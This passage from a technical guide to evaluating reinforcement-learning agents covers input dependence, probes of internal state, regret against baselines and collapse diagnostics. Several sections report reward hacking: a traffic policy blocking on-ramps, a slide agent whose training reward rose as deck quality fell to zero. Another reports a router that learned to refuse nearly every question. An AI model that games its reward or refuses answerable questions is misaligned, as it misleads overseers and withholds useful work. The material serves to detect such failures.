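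An agent can lose much of its input dependence by ignoring the input only occasionally. If the first policy chooses its tool by coin toss on 20% of its turns, it still picks the right tool 90% of the time. But its entropy within one input is now 0.33 and its total entropy is unchanged, so its input dependence falls from 0.69 to 0.37, a loss of nearly half. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove in *RAGEN-2* that if a share α of an agent's responses comes from a template that ignores the input, input dependence falls to at most 1 − α times its former value. Here that limit is 0.55, well above the actual value of 0.37.

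The example also shows how an entropy bonus can do harm. Total entropy was already at its maximum, so the added randomness reduced input dependence by the same amount.

The effective number of actions splits the same way, except that its parts multiply. For the policy that is right 90% of the time, the total is exp(0.37) × exp(0.33), or about 1.44 × 1.38 = 2.

Input dependence should be compared with the amount the tasks require. If 90% of the tasks are factual questions, even a perfect policy has an input dependence of only 0.33, and if all of them are, its input dependence is zero. A low value is therefore a warning sign only when the right action varies from task to task.

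The perfect policy has no entropy within one input, so low entropy there is not a fault in itself. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that reasoning nevertheless needs some variety. They prove, under several assumptions, that GRPO and two related methods concentrate the policy on one solution strategy per problem, and that accuracy above a trivial level requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They use this conflict to explain sudden falls in accuracy under five training methods. Their evidence comes from mathematics, science and coding problems. An agent choosing between two tools needs only one action per task, provided that action is correct.

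### The same split for numbers

For actions that are numbers, variance has a matching identity:

Var(A) = Var(E[A | X]) + E[Var(A | X)]

The first term on the right is the variance across tasks of the agent's average choice. The second is the variance of its choices within a task, averaged over all tasks.

Suppose half of a shopping agent's customers have a budget of $50 and half have $200. If the agent sets its price limit at the budget, the limits have a total variance of 75², or 5,625, all of it between tasks. If it picks $50 or $200 at random, the total is the same, but all of it is within tasks. A third agent sets $40 or $60 for the smaller budget and $180 or $220 for the larger, with equal probability. The variance of its limits is 5,625 between tasks and 250 within them, so 96% of the total comes from differences in budget.

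The variance between tasks detects input dependence only when the average choice differs between tasks. If an agent always chose $125 for one customer and chose $50 or $200 with equal probability for the other, both averages would be $125 and the variance between tasks would be zero. The mutual information would be 0.69, because each choice reveals which customer the agent was serving.

### Why counting overstates input dependence

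The small-sample error in entropy is largest within each task, where attempts are fewest, so it makes input dependence look too high. If the coin-tossing policy attempts each of many tasks twice, both tosses give the same tool on about half the tasks, and the measured entropy for those tasks is zero. The average within-task entropy is then 0.35 instead of 0.69, so the policy appears to have an input dependence of 0.35 even though it ignores its input. With eight attempts per task, the error is about 0.07. Evaluators can estimate the error by randomly shuffling the actions among tasks and recalculating input dependence, then subtract that estimate from the original value.

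The problem is worse when actions have many possible values. *ENVS* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, measures the entropy of the actions themselves within each input. The test used 54 screen states with eight samples from each, and identified an action by its type and approximate screen position. The *ENVS* method produced more varied actions than the base model, while a reinforcement learning method called ARPO produced less varied ones. But these data would be a poor basis for estimating how much actions depend on the input. If all 432 sampled actions were different, simple counts would give ln 432 − ln 8, or 3.99, the highest possible value for 54 inputs, even if the agent had clicked at random.

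### Matching reasoning to its input

The same problem is extreme for reasoning text, because a model almost never writes the same passage twice. Wang, Gui and colleagues use the model's own probabilities instead of counts. They developed their measure to detect template collapse, in which the reasoning text varies between attempts but no longer depends on the task, like the choices of the coin-tossing policy.

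Their calculation uses a training batch of P inputs with G attempts at each:

1. Take the reasoning from one attempt, leaving out the action that follows it.
2. Put that text after each of the P inputs in turn, and add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to its words. This gives P scores.
3. Check whether the input that actually produced the text has the highest score.
4. Repeat for every attempt, and calculate the share of successes.

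This share is the retrieval accuracy. If the reasoning contains no information about its input, each of the P inputs is equally likely to score highest, so chance accuracy is 1/P. That is 1.56% for 64 inputs and 12.5% for the eight in a standard training batch, so retrieval accuracies from batches of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

A second version measures how much better the true input scores than the batch as a whole. For reasoning z from input x_i, it is

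(1 / |z|) × [ ln p(z | x_i) − ln( (1/P) Σ p(z | x_j) ) ]

where |z| is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all P inputs. Suppose a batch has two inputs, and a ten-token text has a log-probability of −10 after its own input and −14 after the other. The bracket is then 0.675, close to its maximum of ln 2, and the result is 0.0675 per token. If both log-probabilities were −12, the result would be zero.

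The bracketed term cannot exceed ln P, so the maximum score per token is lower for longer texts. Reasoning that doubles in length can therefore score lower even if it is just as specific to its task. Wang, Gui and colleagues also standardise the score by its spread across the batch and smooth that spread over time.

### How well the measure tracks success

When training included no countermeasure, the measure fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. The share of outputs in the required format gave no warning, because it could stay near-perfect even when the measure was low.

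Wang, Gui and colleagues then compared runs with different strengths of KL penalty, entropy bonus and task filtering. They used rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to +1. The best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Input dependence was therefore a better guide to success than entropy, though still a modest one. If the comparison had included 30 independent runs, a correlation of 0.39 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.66. Part of the correlation may come from the filtering, which tended to raise both mutual information and task success.

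Other results in *RAGEN-2* are mixed. In models trained on separate quarters of the tasks, the mutual-information measure fell from 0.95 for the quarter with the highest reward variance to 0.73 for the lowest, while success on Sokoban fell from 21.1% to 11.0%. Entropy showed no consistent trend. But in a set of Sokoban runs with different rules for discarding tasks, the run with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest retrieval accuracy (36%), and the run with the lowest success rate (16%) had the highest retrieval accuracy (91%). Across the 12 distinct settings, the rank correlation between success rate and retrieval accuracy works out to about −0.16. The retrieval accuracies were measured when each run's success peaked, so they could not have reflected a later collapse. They show that reasoning can be highly specific to its task and still lead to poor decisions.

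One reason may be that reasoning often restates its input. If a model begins with "the box is two squares left of the target", its text is easy to match to the input, whatever move it then chooses.

### Applying it to actions

The measure in *RAGEN-2* covers reasoning text, not actions, so it would not directly detect an agent that reasons about every brief in detail and then always calls the same tool.

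If the list of tools is short, the evaluator can use the entropy identity. For each input, the evaluator samples the same decision several times, with new reasoning each time, and records which tool the agent chooses. The shuffling correction then removes most of the error from small samples.

Retrieval accuracy is a poor measure for tool names because many tasks share the same right tool. Suppose 64 tasks divide equally between search and the calculator, and an agent always chooses correctly. A search call fits 32 tasks equally well, so guessing among them finds the true one only 3.1% of the time, which is barely above chance even though the policy is perfect. Identifying only whether the call came from a task that needs search or one that needs the calculator gives the appropriate score of 100%.

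Measuring complete calls can instead overstate how much an agent's choice of tool depends on the brief. If an agent always searches but copies its query from the brief, its calls are easy to match to their briefs, so retrieval accuracy would be high even though the choice of tool never changes. Measuring tool names and arguments separately helps avoid this problem.

If the evaluator swaps the input but keeps the original reasoning before the call, that reasoning may determine the action by itself, and the input will appear not to matter. If the evaluator removes the reasoning, the test puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The safest method is to generate new reasoning after each input and average the probability of the recorded call over several samples. With 128 calls, eight inputs and ten samples per input, the evaluator generates 80 passages of reasoning and scores each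 call after each passage, for a total of 10,240 scores.

### Looking for the task's state inside an agent

All these measures use what an agent writes or does. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) looked inside the network to test whether agents that earn reward have learned the state of their task or a shortcut.

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise, the environment draws one at random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the episode ends in an accepting state, such as the even state in the parity task, and 0 otherwise.

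Because the automaton is known, the best possible success rate can be calculated exactly. In the parity task, a perfect agent always wins when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time when it doesn't. Each case occurs half the time, so its success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins 50% of the time, which is 67% of the best possible rate.

Allchin then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the automaton's state from the network's activations. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. As a control, Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states to confirm that it could represent them.

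The table compares a deliberately weak training method, A2C, with PPO. The second task tracks the remainder when a binary number is divided by 3. Each figure averages five runs of a small recurrent network:

| Task | Method | Reward, as a share of the best possible | Random play | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A2C | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Parity | PPO | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
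| Remainder after division by 3 | PPO | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Training directly on the states gave probe gaps of about 0.46 and 0.60, so even PPO left much of the state unlearned. Training A2C for five times as long raised its reward on the division task to 0.95 and its probe gap to 0.34, but made no difference on parity.

Allchin proposes that difficulty depends on whether any symbol merges two states, taking both to the same next state. In the parity task, no symbol does, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them as they are, so the agent has to keep count from the beginning. If the state depended only on the last symbol, a short memory would be enough. To test this, Allchin generated 153 new automata. Agents failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 in which no symbol merges two states, and in 20 of the 50 others. Failure meant that the probe recovered less than half of the possible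 improvement over guessing the most common state.

Agents rarely earned high reward without encoding the state. Of the 106 failures, only two earned at least 85% of the best possible reward, and the median was 48%. In most cases, low reward alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not the cause. Agents fell clearly short on reward in nine of the hand-picked tasks, and their probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. An agent that had to steer a barcode checksum encoded almost nothing about the state. An agent that had to finish on the sequence 1000 encoded the state well but earned only 41% of the best possible reward.

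### Information an agent has but does not use

A successful probe shows that the state is present in the network, but not that it affects the agent's choices. Allchin tested this on a similar task (finishing on the sequence 101) by editing the activations to represent a different state and checking whether the action changed to match. The action changed to match in 4% to 47% of cases across five runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the runs, the edit worked no better than a random one.

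*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in language models that received instructions but no further training for the task. The models navigated a small grid and shopped in WebShop while a probe estimated which available action would lead to the best outcome. In the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, while the model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2%. In WebShop, only the probe was right in about 40% to 44% of situations, and only the model was right in about 8% to 13%.

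Editing activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on these models' choices. An edit learned from how activations naturally differ between better and worse actions worked more reliably. Combined with the probe, it raised the largest model's WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452. An agent may therefore fail a relevant-change test even though its activations reflect the change, so the failure alone does not show what kind of training the agent needs.

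In Allchin's own limited test on language models, models from the Qwen2.5 family received the automaton tasks as text and had to act without written reasoning. Even before training, a 3-billion-parameter model encoded part of the state in short episodes. On a task with five states, the probe's accuracy, averaged over the states, was 61% after eight steps but close to the chance level of 20% after 24.

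Allchin then trained that model with PPO on a seven-state task. An agent that remembered only the last symbol could have earned at most 71% of the best possible reward, and one that remembered the last four could have earned 96%. Five of the six runs first levelled off at roughly half to two thirds of the best possible reward, then briefly came close to the maximum. Four of those five later collapsed, earning less than random play. In two of the collapsed runs, a probe could still recover much of the state. Every language model that earned high reward showed some trace of the state.

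These are preliminary results from one researcher on artificial tasks. Real workflows may be easier than these tasks, since agents learned all of the simple automata that Allchin derived from seven business and clinical process logs.

### Following the input for the wrong reason

High input dependence can come from a shortcut. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with the web-index label, every factual question in training had the label and no mathematics problem did. On this data, an agent that searches whenever it sees the label behaves the same as one that searches whenever the question is factual. Both have an input dependence of 0.69 if the two kinds of question are equally common.

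To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can test each kind of question with and without the label, using equal numbers of all four combinations. If the agent responds to the question, the mutual information with the choice of tool is 0.69 nats for the kind of question and zero for the label. If the agent responds to the label, these two values are swapped.

An agent can also respond to the right feature in the wrong way. Suppose it uses the calculator for every factual question and search for every sum. It never picks the right tool, but its total entropy (0.69), entropy within one input (zero) and input dependence (0.69) are the same as the perfect policy's.

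## Measuring regret against a strong baseline

Coverage and input dependence don't distinguish an agent that always picks the wrong tool from a perfect one, but a score does. Regret compares that score with a strong baseline's, which matters because 60% accuracy is poor if a simple rule reaches 80% but good if nothing else exceeds 40%.

### Regret as a lower bound

Let J(π) be the average score of policy π on a set of tasks, and let π* be the best possible policy. Regret against the best possible policy is

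J(π*) − J(π)

Evaluators can rarely calculate this, because they don't know the best policy. They can instead run a baseline b on the same tasks and calculate

Regret = J(b) − J(π)

Regret against the best policy equals regret against the baseline plus J(π*) − J(b), the amount by which the baseline falls short of the best policy. That amount is never negative, so regret against the baseline is a lower bound on regret against the best policy. An agent with negative regret against the baseline has beaten it but may still be far from the best policy.

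At step 200, Kumar and Arunachalam's slide agent had an average deck quality of 0.724. Claude Opus 4.6, the expert model that produced its demonstrations, scored 0.794 on the same briefs, so the agent's regret against the expert was 0.070. The best possible policy would score at least 0.794 and at most 1, the maximum quality score, so the agent's regret against that policy was between 0.070 and 0.276, apart from sampling error. By step 1,000, the agent scored zero, and its regret against the expert was 0.794.

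Regret for a single task i is b_i − a_i, the baseline's score minus the agent's. The average of these values can hide losses. At step 200 the slide agent scored 0.180 higher than the untuned model on average, but it did worse on 12 of the 48 briefs. Averaging only the losses prevents gains elsewhere from cancelling them:

Shortfall = (1/n) Σ max(0, b_i − a_i)

An agent that scores 0.2 above the baseline on half its tasks and 0.2 below it on the other half has a regret of zero but a shortfall of 0.1, because the shortfall counts only the losses. Random variation inflates the shortfall, since chance gains don't offset chance losses, so each task needs several attempts.

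Grouping tasks by difficulty can also expose a loss that the average hides. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compares ways of choosing a shortlist from 3,251 tools before an agent picks one. A fixed list of five tools contained the correct one for 64.7% of queries, while a list of varying length contained it for 61.9%. But the fixed list contained the correct tool for none of the hard queries, where that tool ranked between 6th and 20th.

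Normalised regret makes tasks with different scales comparable. It divides regret by the gap between the baseline and a floor f, such as random choice or the untrained model:

[J(b) − J(π)] / [J(b) − J(f)]

A value of 0 means the agent matches the baseline, and 1 means it only matches the floor. With the untuned model's 0.544 as the floor, the slide agent's normalised regret was 0.070/0.250, or 0.28, at step 200 and about 3.2 at step 1,000. Kumar and Arunachalam report that the step-200 agent achieved 91.2% of the expert's quality. That figure uses a floor of zero, and by the same calculation the untuned model had already achieved 68.5%. When the baseline barely exceeds the floor, a small error in the agent's score changes normalised regret a great deal.

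### Choosing the baseline

| Baseline | What regret against it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Whether the agent has learned anything | Usually easy to beat |
| Best single fixed action | Whether adapting to the input helps | A collapsed agent can match it |
| Hand-written rule | Whether the agent does more than follow an obvious pattern | Depends on the quality of the rule |
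| Model before reinforcement learning | Whether training helped overall | May be poor at the task |
| Earlier checkpoint | Whether the agent has got worse since | May already have the same bad habit |
| Expert model | How much better a capable agent does with the same tools | May cost more to run and have faults of its own |
| Oracle that picks the best tool for each task | How much better choices could add | May use information no agent can have |

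Random choice is a useful baseline for checking a high score. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) describes an example with 58 tools, of which three to five are relevant to a typical task. If four are relevant, a random shortlist of 40 tools contains at least one of them 99.3% of the time, so a system with a 99% success rate at that length may have learned nothing about which tools are relevant.

A collapsed policy can have zero regret against a weak baseline. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes three versions of a router, a program that decides which language model should answer each question. All three almost always chose the same small model, and changing the features they received made practically no difference. Their accuracy on a set of 3,000 general instructions matched the 79.3% achieved by always predicting the most common choice. Compared with an oracle, a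 stronger baseline, the router fell short by 7.9 points on those instructions, 28 points on a general-knowledge exam and 44 points on medical questions.

A large model is not necessarily a strong baseline. GPT OSS 120B has 120 billion parameters, but it scored only 0.249 in Kumar and Arunachalam's comparison because it often failed to write tool calls in the required format. Measured against that model, the slide agent's regret at step 200 would have been −0.475, making a mediocre agent look excellent.

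A hand-written rule is often harder to beat than the best fixed action. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tested 14 models twice on the same 294 questions. The best single model was correct both times on 245 questions, and an oracle that chose a model for each question reached 274. A table that assigned one model to each of seven task types reached 266. A learned router that scored 260 would beat the best single model but not the table. Lee chose the table's entries using the same questions on which it was scored, so 266 is probably optimistic.

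### The sign of a shortcut

A reward shortcut has a characteristic sign, in which the agent beats the baseline on training reward but loses to it on the intended measure:

J_train(π) > J_train(b) and J_intended(π) < J_intended(b)

An agent that exploits a reward shortcut has negative regret against the baseline on the training reward and positive regret on the intended measure. Only the signs matter, because the two scores may have different units.

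The idea has a formal basis in research on reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a training reward unhackable if raising it could never lower the true reward. They proved that if every possible policy is allowed, this condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking that starts from a base policy. The training reward is a sensible substitute for the true reward only if the two correlate in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that training reward earns less true reward than the base policy.

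In one test, a policy controlled a few self-driving cars in simulated traffic. The training reward was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The policy learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving while the cars behind the block waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 for the base policy, which imitated human drivers, to −57,380. Training directly on the true reward raised it to −930, so the task was learnable. The true reward also fell below the base policy's in the four other environments.

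The slide agent's record shows the sign clearly once training goes past step 200:

| Agent | Baseline | Regret on training reward | Regret on deck quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | Untuned model | about −0.36 | −0.180 |
| Step 1,000 | Step 200 | −0.46 to −0.51 | 0.724 |
| Step 1,000 | Untuned model | −0.82 to −0.87 | 0.544 |

The training figures are approximate because they average rewards over the steps around each checkpoint. At step 200, the agent had improved on both scores.

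The choice of baseline affects how early developers can detect a shortcut. A later checkpoint with a quality of 0.60 would still beat the untuned model, so that comparison would show no sign of a shortcut. Compared with the step-200 checkpoint, it would have a regret of 0.124. Developers who keep the checkpoint that scores best on the intended measure can therefore detect a decline that they would miss if they compared only with the untuned model.

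Deck quality also contributed to the training reward, so it was not a fully independent measure. A shortcut that raised the quality score, such as padding slides with topic words, might not have produced this sign.

### A router that learned to refuse

An agent can lose to its baseline on the intended measure without having found a shortcut. Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provides an example from January 2026. Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching passages of text and giving them to a language model along with the question. For each question, a router chose one of five actions:

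- fetch two passages and answer only from them, or refuse if they don't support an answer
- do the same with five passages
- do the same with ten passages
- fetch five passages and answer without that restriction
- refuse immediately, without fetching anything

The reward added points for correct answers and appropriate refusals, and subtracted points for tokens used, wrong answers and inappropriate refusals. One set of weights emphasised quality and another emphasised cost. Nunepalli ran all five actions on each question in the training log, then trained routers on the logged results, without trial and error, to predict which action would earn the most reward. A weighted version gave more weight to questions where the best action beat the second-best by a wide margin.

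The test used 200 questions, some of them unanswerable. The baseline always took the single action with the highest average reward on those same questions, which was to fetch two passages and answer only from them.

| Reward weights | Router | Router's reward | Best fixed action's reward | Regret | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Ordinary | −0.029 | −0.042 | −0.013 | 27.5% | 29.5% |
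| Quality | Weighted | −0.135 | −0.024 | 0.111 | 29.0% | 18.5% |
| Cost | Ordinary | −0.364 | −0.017 | 0.347 | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| Cost | Weighted | −0.380 | −0.032 | 0.347 | 0.0% | 100% |

Three of the four routers did worse than a rule that takes the same action for every question. The weighted quality router was slightly more accurate than this fixed action, but it used 833 tokens per question instead of 246. The ordinary quality router's apparent success is doubtful because the same fixed action, with the same weights, scored −0.042 in one evaluation and −0.024 in another, a larger difference than the router's gain.

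Nunepalli attributes the refusals to a reward that makes refusing look attractive when answers are expensive and often wrong. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 0.5, answering costs c, and refusing earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, the average reward for answering is

p − 0.5(1 − p) − c = 1.5p − 0.5 − c

Answering is worthwhile only if p exceeds (0.5 + c)/1.5. The threshold is 40% when c is 0.1 and 60% when c is 0.4, so a model that is right half the time should answer every question at the lower cost and refuse every question at the higher one. A bonus for refusing raises the threshold, as a higher cost does. If the designers wanted correct answers, an agent trained by reinforcement learning with c at 0.4 would show the sign of a shortcut, because refusing would earn more training reward and leave accuracy at zero.

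Nunepalli's cost routers don't fit that description, because refusing everything earned far less of their own reward than the fixed action. Their training objective is probably the reason, since the ordinary router learned which action won on each question but not by how much. Suppose refusal wins by 0.1 on 60% of questions and loses by 1 on the rest. A router that can't tell these questions apart will always predict refusal, the most frequent winner, and lose 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 on average.

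The weighting may have made matters worse. When answering is the right choice, several of the answering actions often succeed, so the best one scores only slightly better than the next. Those questions then get little weight, and the questions where refusal wins can dominate. The policy would then collapse even without a reward shortcut.

### The best single tool and the best tool for each task

Regret against the best fixed action can't show how much an agent would gain by choosing differently for each task. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, defined a measure of that potential gain for tools that diagnose chest X-rays. Let ℓ be the loss, a penalty for a wrong diagnosis, and let p_k be tool k's output for an image whose correct label is y. The best single tool has the average loss

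R_single = min over k of E[ℓ(p_k, y)]

R_oracle is the lowest average loss that any policy could achieve from the image, the question and the tools' outputs. The gap is

Δ = R_single − R_oracle

It can't be negative, because always trusting one tool is among the policies available to the oracle.

Gan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to consult up to six diagnostic tools and combine their results. Its accuracy averaged 82.2% across six test sets, compared with 74.7% for the best single tool, CheXzero. A majority vote among the tools reached 77.6%, so more than a third of the improvement over CheXzero required no training. Using the tool that seemed best for each disease gave only 73.4%. This rule did badly on a pneumonia test, where it scored 49.2%, the same as CheXagent. CheXagent was the most accurate of the six tools on the two training datasets, but that advantage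 did not carry over.

The agent itself seems to have developed the same habit when Gan and colleagues limited it to one tool per case. On a dataset absent from its training, it had the same accuracy as CheXagent (50.7%) and the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The agent had therefore probably settled on CheXagent, although CheXzero would have been 60.3% accurate. With up to three tools, the agent's accuracy on that dataset was 69.0%.

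Many studies, as well as Gan and colleagues' accuracy graphs, use a more generous oracle, which is given the correct answer and succeeds whenever at least one tool is right. This oracle's score can be almost meaningless for yes-or-no questions. If six tools each answered by tossing a coin, at least one would be right 98.4% of the time. The oracle would beat the best single tool by 48 points, but no agent could use the coin tosses to improve a diagnosis.

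Luck similarly inflates an oracle's score when the oracle chooses among policies that succeed only some of the time. For *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in random seed. They sampled 16 answers from each copy on each of 240 geometry problems, and counted a problem as covered if a copy's success rate on it was at least 10%. Choosing the best copy for each problem raised coverage by 11.3 points over the best single copy.

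To see how much of this was luck, they shuffled each problem's correct and incorrect answers among the five copies, which removed any real differences in skill. The gap still averaged 9.6 points. When they chose the best copies using half the answers and scored them on the other half, the gap was only 2.0 points. A real advantage might still exist, since in simulations their test detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time.

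Even when the gap between a router and a hindsight oracle is real, the router may be unable to close it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) compared eight language models on four benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the best practical router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that advantage. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that 21 routing methods reached similar accuracy, well below the oracle's. It suggests that routers may need to see the beginning of a model's attempt, because the question alone isn't enough to predict which model will succeed. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that routers often miss the only model with the correct answer. Large regret against a hindsight oracle is therefore normal and weak evidence of collapse.

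A fairer test gives the agent the correct tool in advance. *AutoTool* (2025) reports this test on five benchmarks, where the agent averaged 42.7% with the correct tool supplied and 42.0% when it chose for itself. Choosing its own tools therefore lowered the agent's average by only 0.7 percentage points, although it could still have used the tools badly.

### How certain the difference is

Running the agent and the baseline on the same tasks makes regret more precise, because hard tasks tend to lower both scores. With d_i as the regret on task i and s_d as the standard deviation of these values, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

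mean of d_i ± 1.96 × s_d / √n

Suppose a baseline answers 60% of 200 questions correctly and an agent answers 50%, so the agent's regret is 10 points. Treating the results as separate samples gives an interval from about 0 to 20 points. If only the baseline is right on 30 questions and only the agent is right on 10, pairing the results by question narrows the interval to about 4 to 16. Narrowing the paired interval to 2 points either side would take about 1,800 questions.

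McNemar's test compares two systems using only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least that uneven. The same method works for wins and losses, leaving out ties. Against the untuned model, the slide agent at step 200 won on 34 briefs, tied on 2 and lost on 12. If the two were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 600 comparisons, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck, even with only 48 briefs.

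Choosing the best fixed action on the test data makes the baseline look too good, because the winner is partly determined by luck. It also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. On 200 school mathematics problems, Shihab and colleagues found a 20.0-point gap between the oracle and the best of eight models. The ordinary interval was 14.7 to 26.2 points, but the interval that accounted for choosing the best model was 4.1 to 35.6. Their method is deliberately cautious. Choosing the baseline on separate data avoids the problem.

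Repeating an evaluation can also change its result. In Lee's test, 5.37% of the individual scores changed between two runs with identical settings that were supposed to remove randomness. Scoring the same results in ten reasonable ways put five different models in first place.

More test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Cakiroglu and colleagues' five copies differed only in their random seeds, yet their average success rates ranged from 35.5% to 37.6%. A regret of 2 percentage points between two agents, each trained once, could easily come from the seed.

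### Errors in the intended measure

Random grading errors shrink regret. If a grader marks a share e of right answers wrong and the same share of wrong answers right, an agent with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The measured regret is then (1 − 2e) times the true regret, where e is the error rate. With a 10% error rate, a true regret of 20 points is measured as 16. Adding more questions narrows the confidence interval but doesn't change this bias.

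Errors that favour one side are more serious because they can reverse the sign of regret. On the slide task, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the expert baseline and the judge of visual appeal, so it might have favoured its own decks. Kumar and Arunachalam argue that bias can't explain their results because their agent sometimes beat Claude. But a biased judge can still rank the other side higher when the difference in quality is large enough. The grading method also mattered in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, where the measured loss from the router's collapse on the general-knowledge exam was 13 points larger with exact answer matching than with a language-model judge.

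A correctly measured score can also reward the wrong behaviour. If 5% of X-rays show a disease, a tool that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but finds no cases. In Gan and colleagues' tests, the untuned model's average accuracy was only 1.8 points below CheXzero's, but its F1 score was 0.257 compared with 0.510. Its regret against CheXzero therefore looks negligible when measured by accuracy but large when measured by F1.

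### When no strong baseline exists

New kinds of task may have no expert model or good rule to serve as a baseline. Positive regret against a weak baseline is still informative, because an agent that scores below it must also fall short of the best policy, but zero or negative regret shows very little. Evaluators can run several weak baselines and use the strongest, provided they choose it on separate tasks. They can also build small versions of the task with a known best score, as Allchin did with automata.

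Another baseline is the best of several attempts by the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If that model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, at least one of four will succeed 76% of the time. This is a hindsight oracle, since the best attempt is chosen after the results are known, but it shows what the model could do before training. The attempts should not all come from the trained agent. An agent that calls `review_deck` on every turn would produce four empty decks, and its regret against the best of them would be zero.

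## Combining the measures, at a checkpoint and during training

A collapsed agent can ignore every typo, use almost as many tools as a good specialist and have little regret on an ordinary set of tasks. Each result looks healthy on its own, but the measures are harder to misread together because different faults produce different patterns of results.

### Reading the results together

In the table, the reference is a policy that does the same tasks well.

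| Action coverage | After an irrelevant change | After a relevant change | Regret | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the reference's, even if low | Choice stays the same | Choice moves to the right action | Low | Sound specialist |
| Below the reference's | Stays the same | Stays the same | High on tasks that need another action | Frozen agent (policy collapse) |
| High | Moves | Seldom reaches the right action | High | Erratic agent |
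| Like the reference's | Moves only with one cue | Stays the same unless the cue changes too | Low until the cue stops matching the task | Cue-driven agent |
| Like the reference's | Stays the same | Moves to a wrong action | High | Agent that confuses its tools |
| Like the reference's | Stays the same | Moves to the right action | High | Right tools, used badly |
| Below the reference's | Stays the same | Stays the same | Low on every kind of task | Interchangeable tools, or a change that was not relevant |

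To illustrate the first four rows with numbers, suppose an assistant has four tools: search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. Factual questions that need search make up 90% of its tasks, and sums that need the calculator make up the other 10%. Every factual question happens to carry a "reference" label, and no sum does. An agent succeeds 80% of the time when it picks the right tool and 20% of the time when it picks the wrong one. The baseline always picks the right tool, so it scores 80%.

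The sound specialist picks the right tool 95% of the time and otherwise confuses search with the calculator. The frozen agent always searches. The erratic agent always picks the same tool for the same wording of a request, but a new wording is equally likely to lead to any of the four tools. The cue-driven agent searches when it sees the label and uses the calculator when it doesn't.

The evaluator rewords each request, then separately adds or removes the label. For the relevant change, it replaces a factual question with a sum, or the reverse, and leaves the label unchanged. Excess flips are the flip rate minus the noise floor.

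| Agent | Effective number of tools | Excess flips after rewording | Excess flips after switching the label | Follow rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound specialist | 1.5 | 0 points | 0 points | 90% | 3 points |
| Frozen | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6 |
| Erratic | 4.0 | 75 | 75 | 6% | 45 |
| Cue-driven | 1.4 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

A coverage rule requiring an effective number of at least 2 would wrongly reject the sound specialist and pass only the erratic agent.

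The frozen agent gets a perfect result on both irrelevant changes, and its regret is small because most tasks need search anyway. With 200 separate tasks per agent, the difference between the frozen agent's score and the specialist's would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The relevant change distinguishes them with far less data, since the specialist would follow the change in about 18 of 20 pairs and the frozen agent in none. The frozen agent's regret on the sums alone would be 60 points, which would also reveal the problem.

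The erratic agent has the highest possible coverage and the highest input dependence, 1.39 compared with the specialist's 0.21, because the wording fully determines its choice. It would therefore rank best of the four agents on both measures. An agent that picked a tool at random on every attempt would have the same coverage and regret, but its noise floor would be 75%, so its excess flips would be zero. For this reason, evaluators should report the noise floor as well as the excess.

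The cue-driven agent has the lowest regret of the four. Its coverage matches a perfect policy's, and rewording the tasks doesn't change its tool choices. If the label appeared on half of all tasks at random, the agent would pick the right tool half the time and its regret would rise to 30 points. The relevant-change test catches the agent only because it leaves the label in place. If the evaluator swapped whole tasks, including their labels, the agent's follow rate would be 100%.

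### From cheap tests to costly ones

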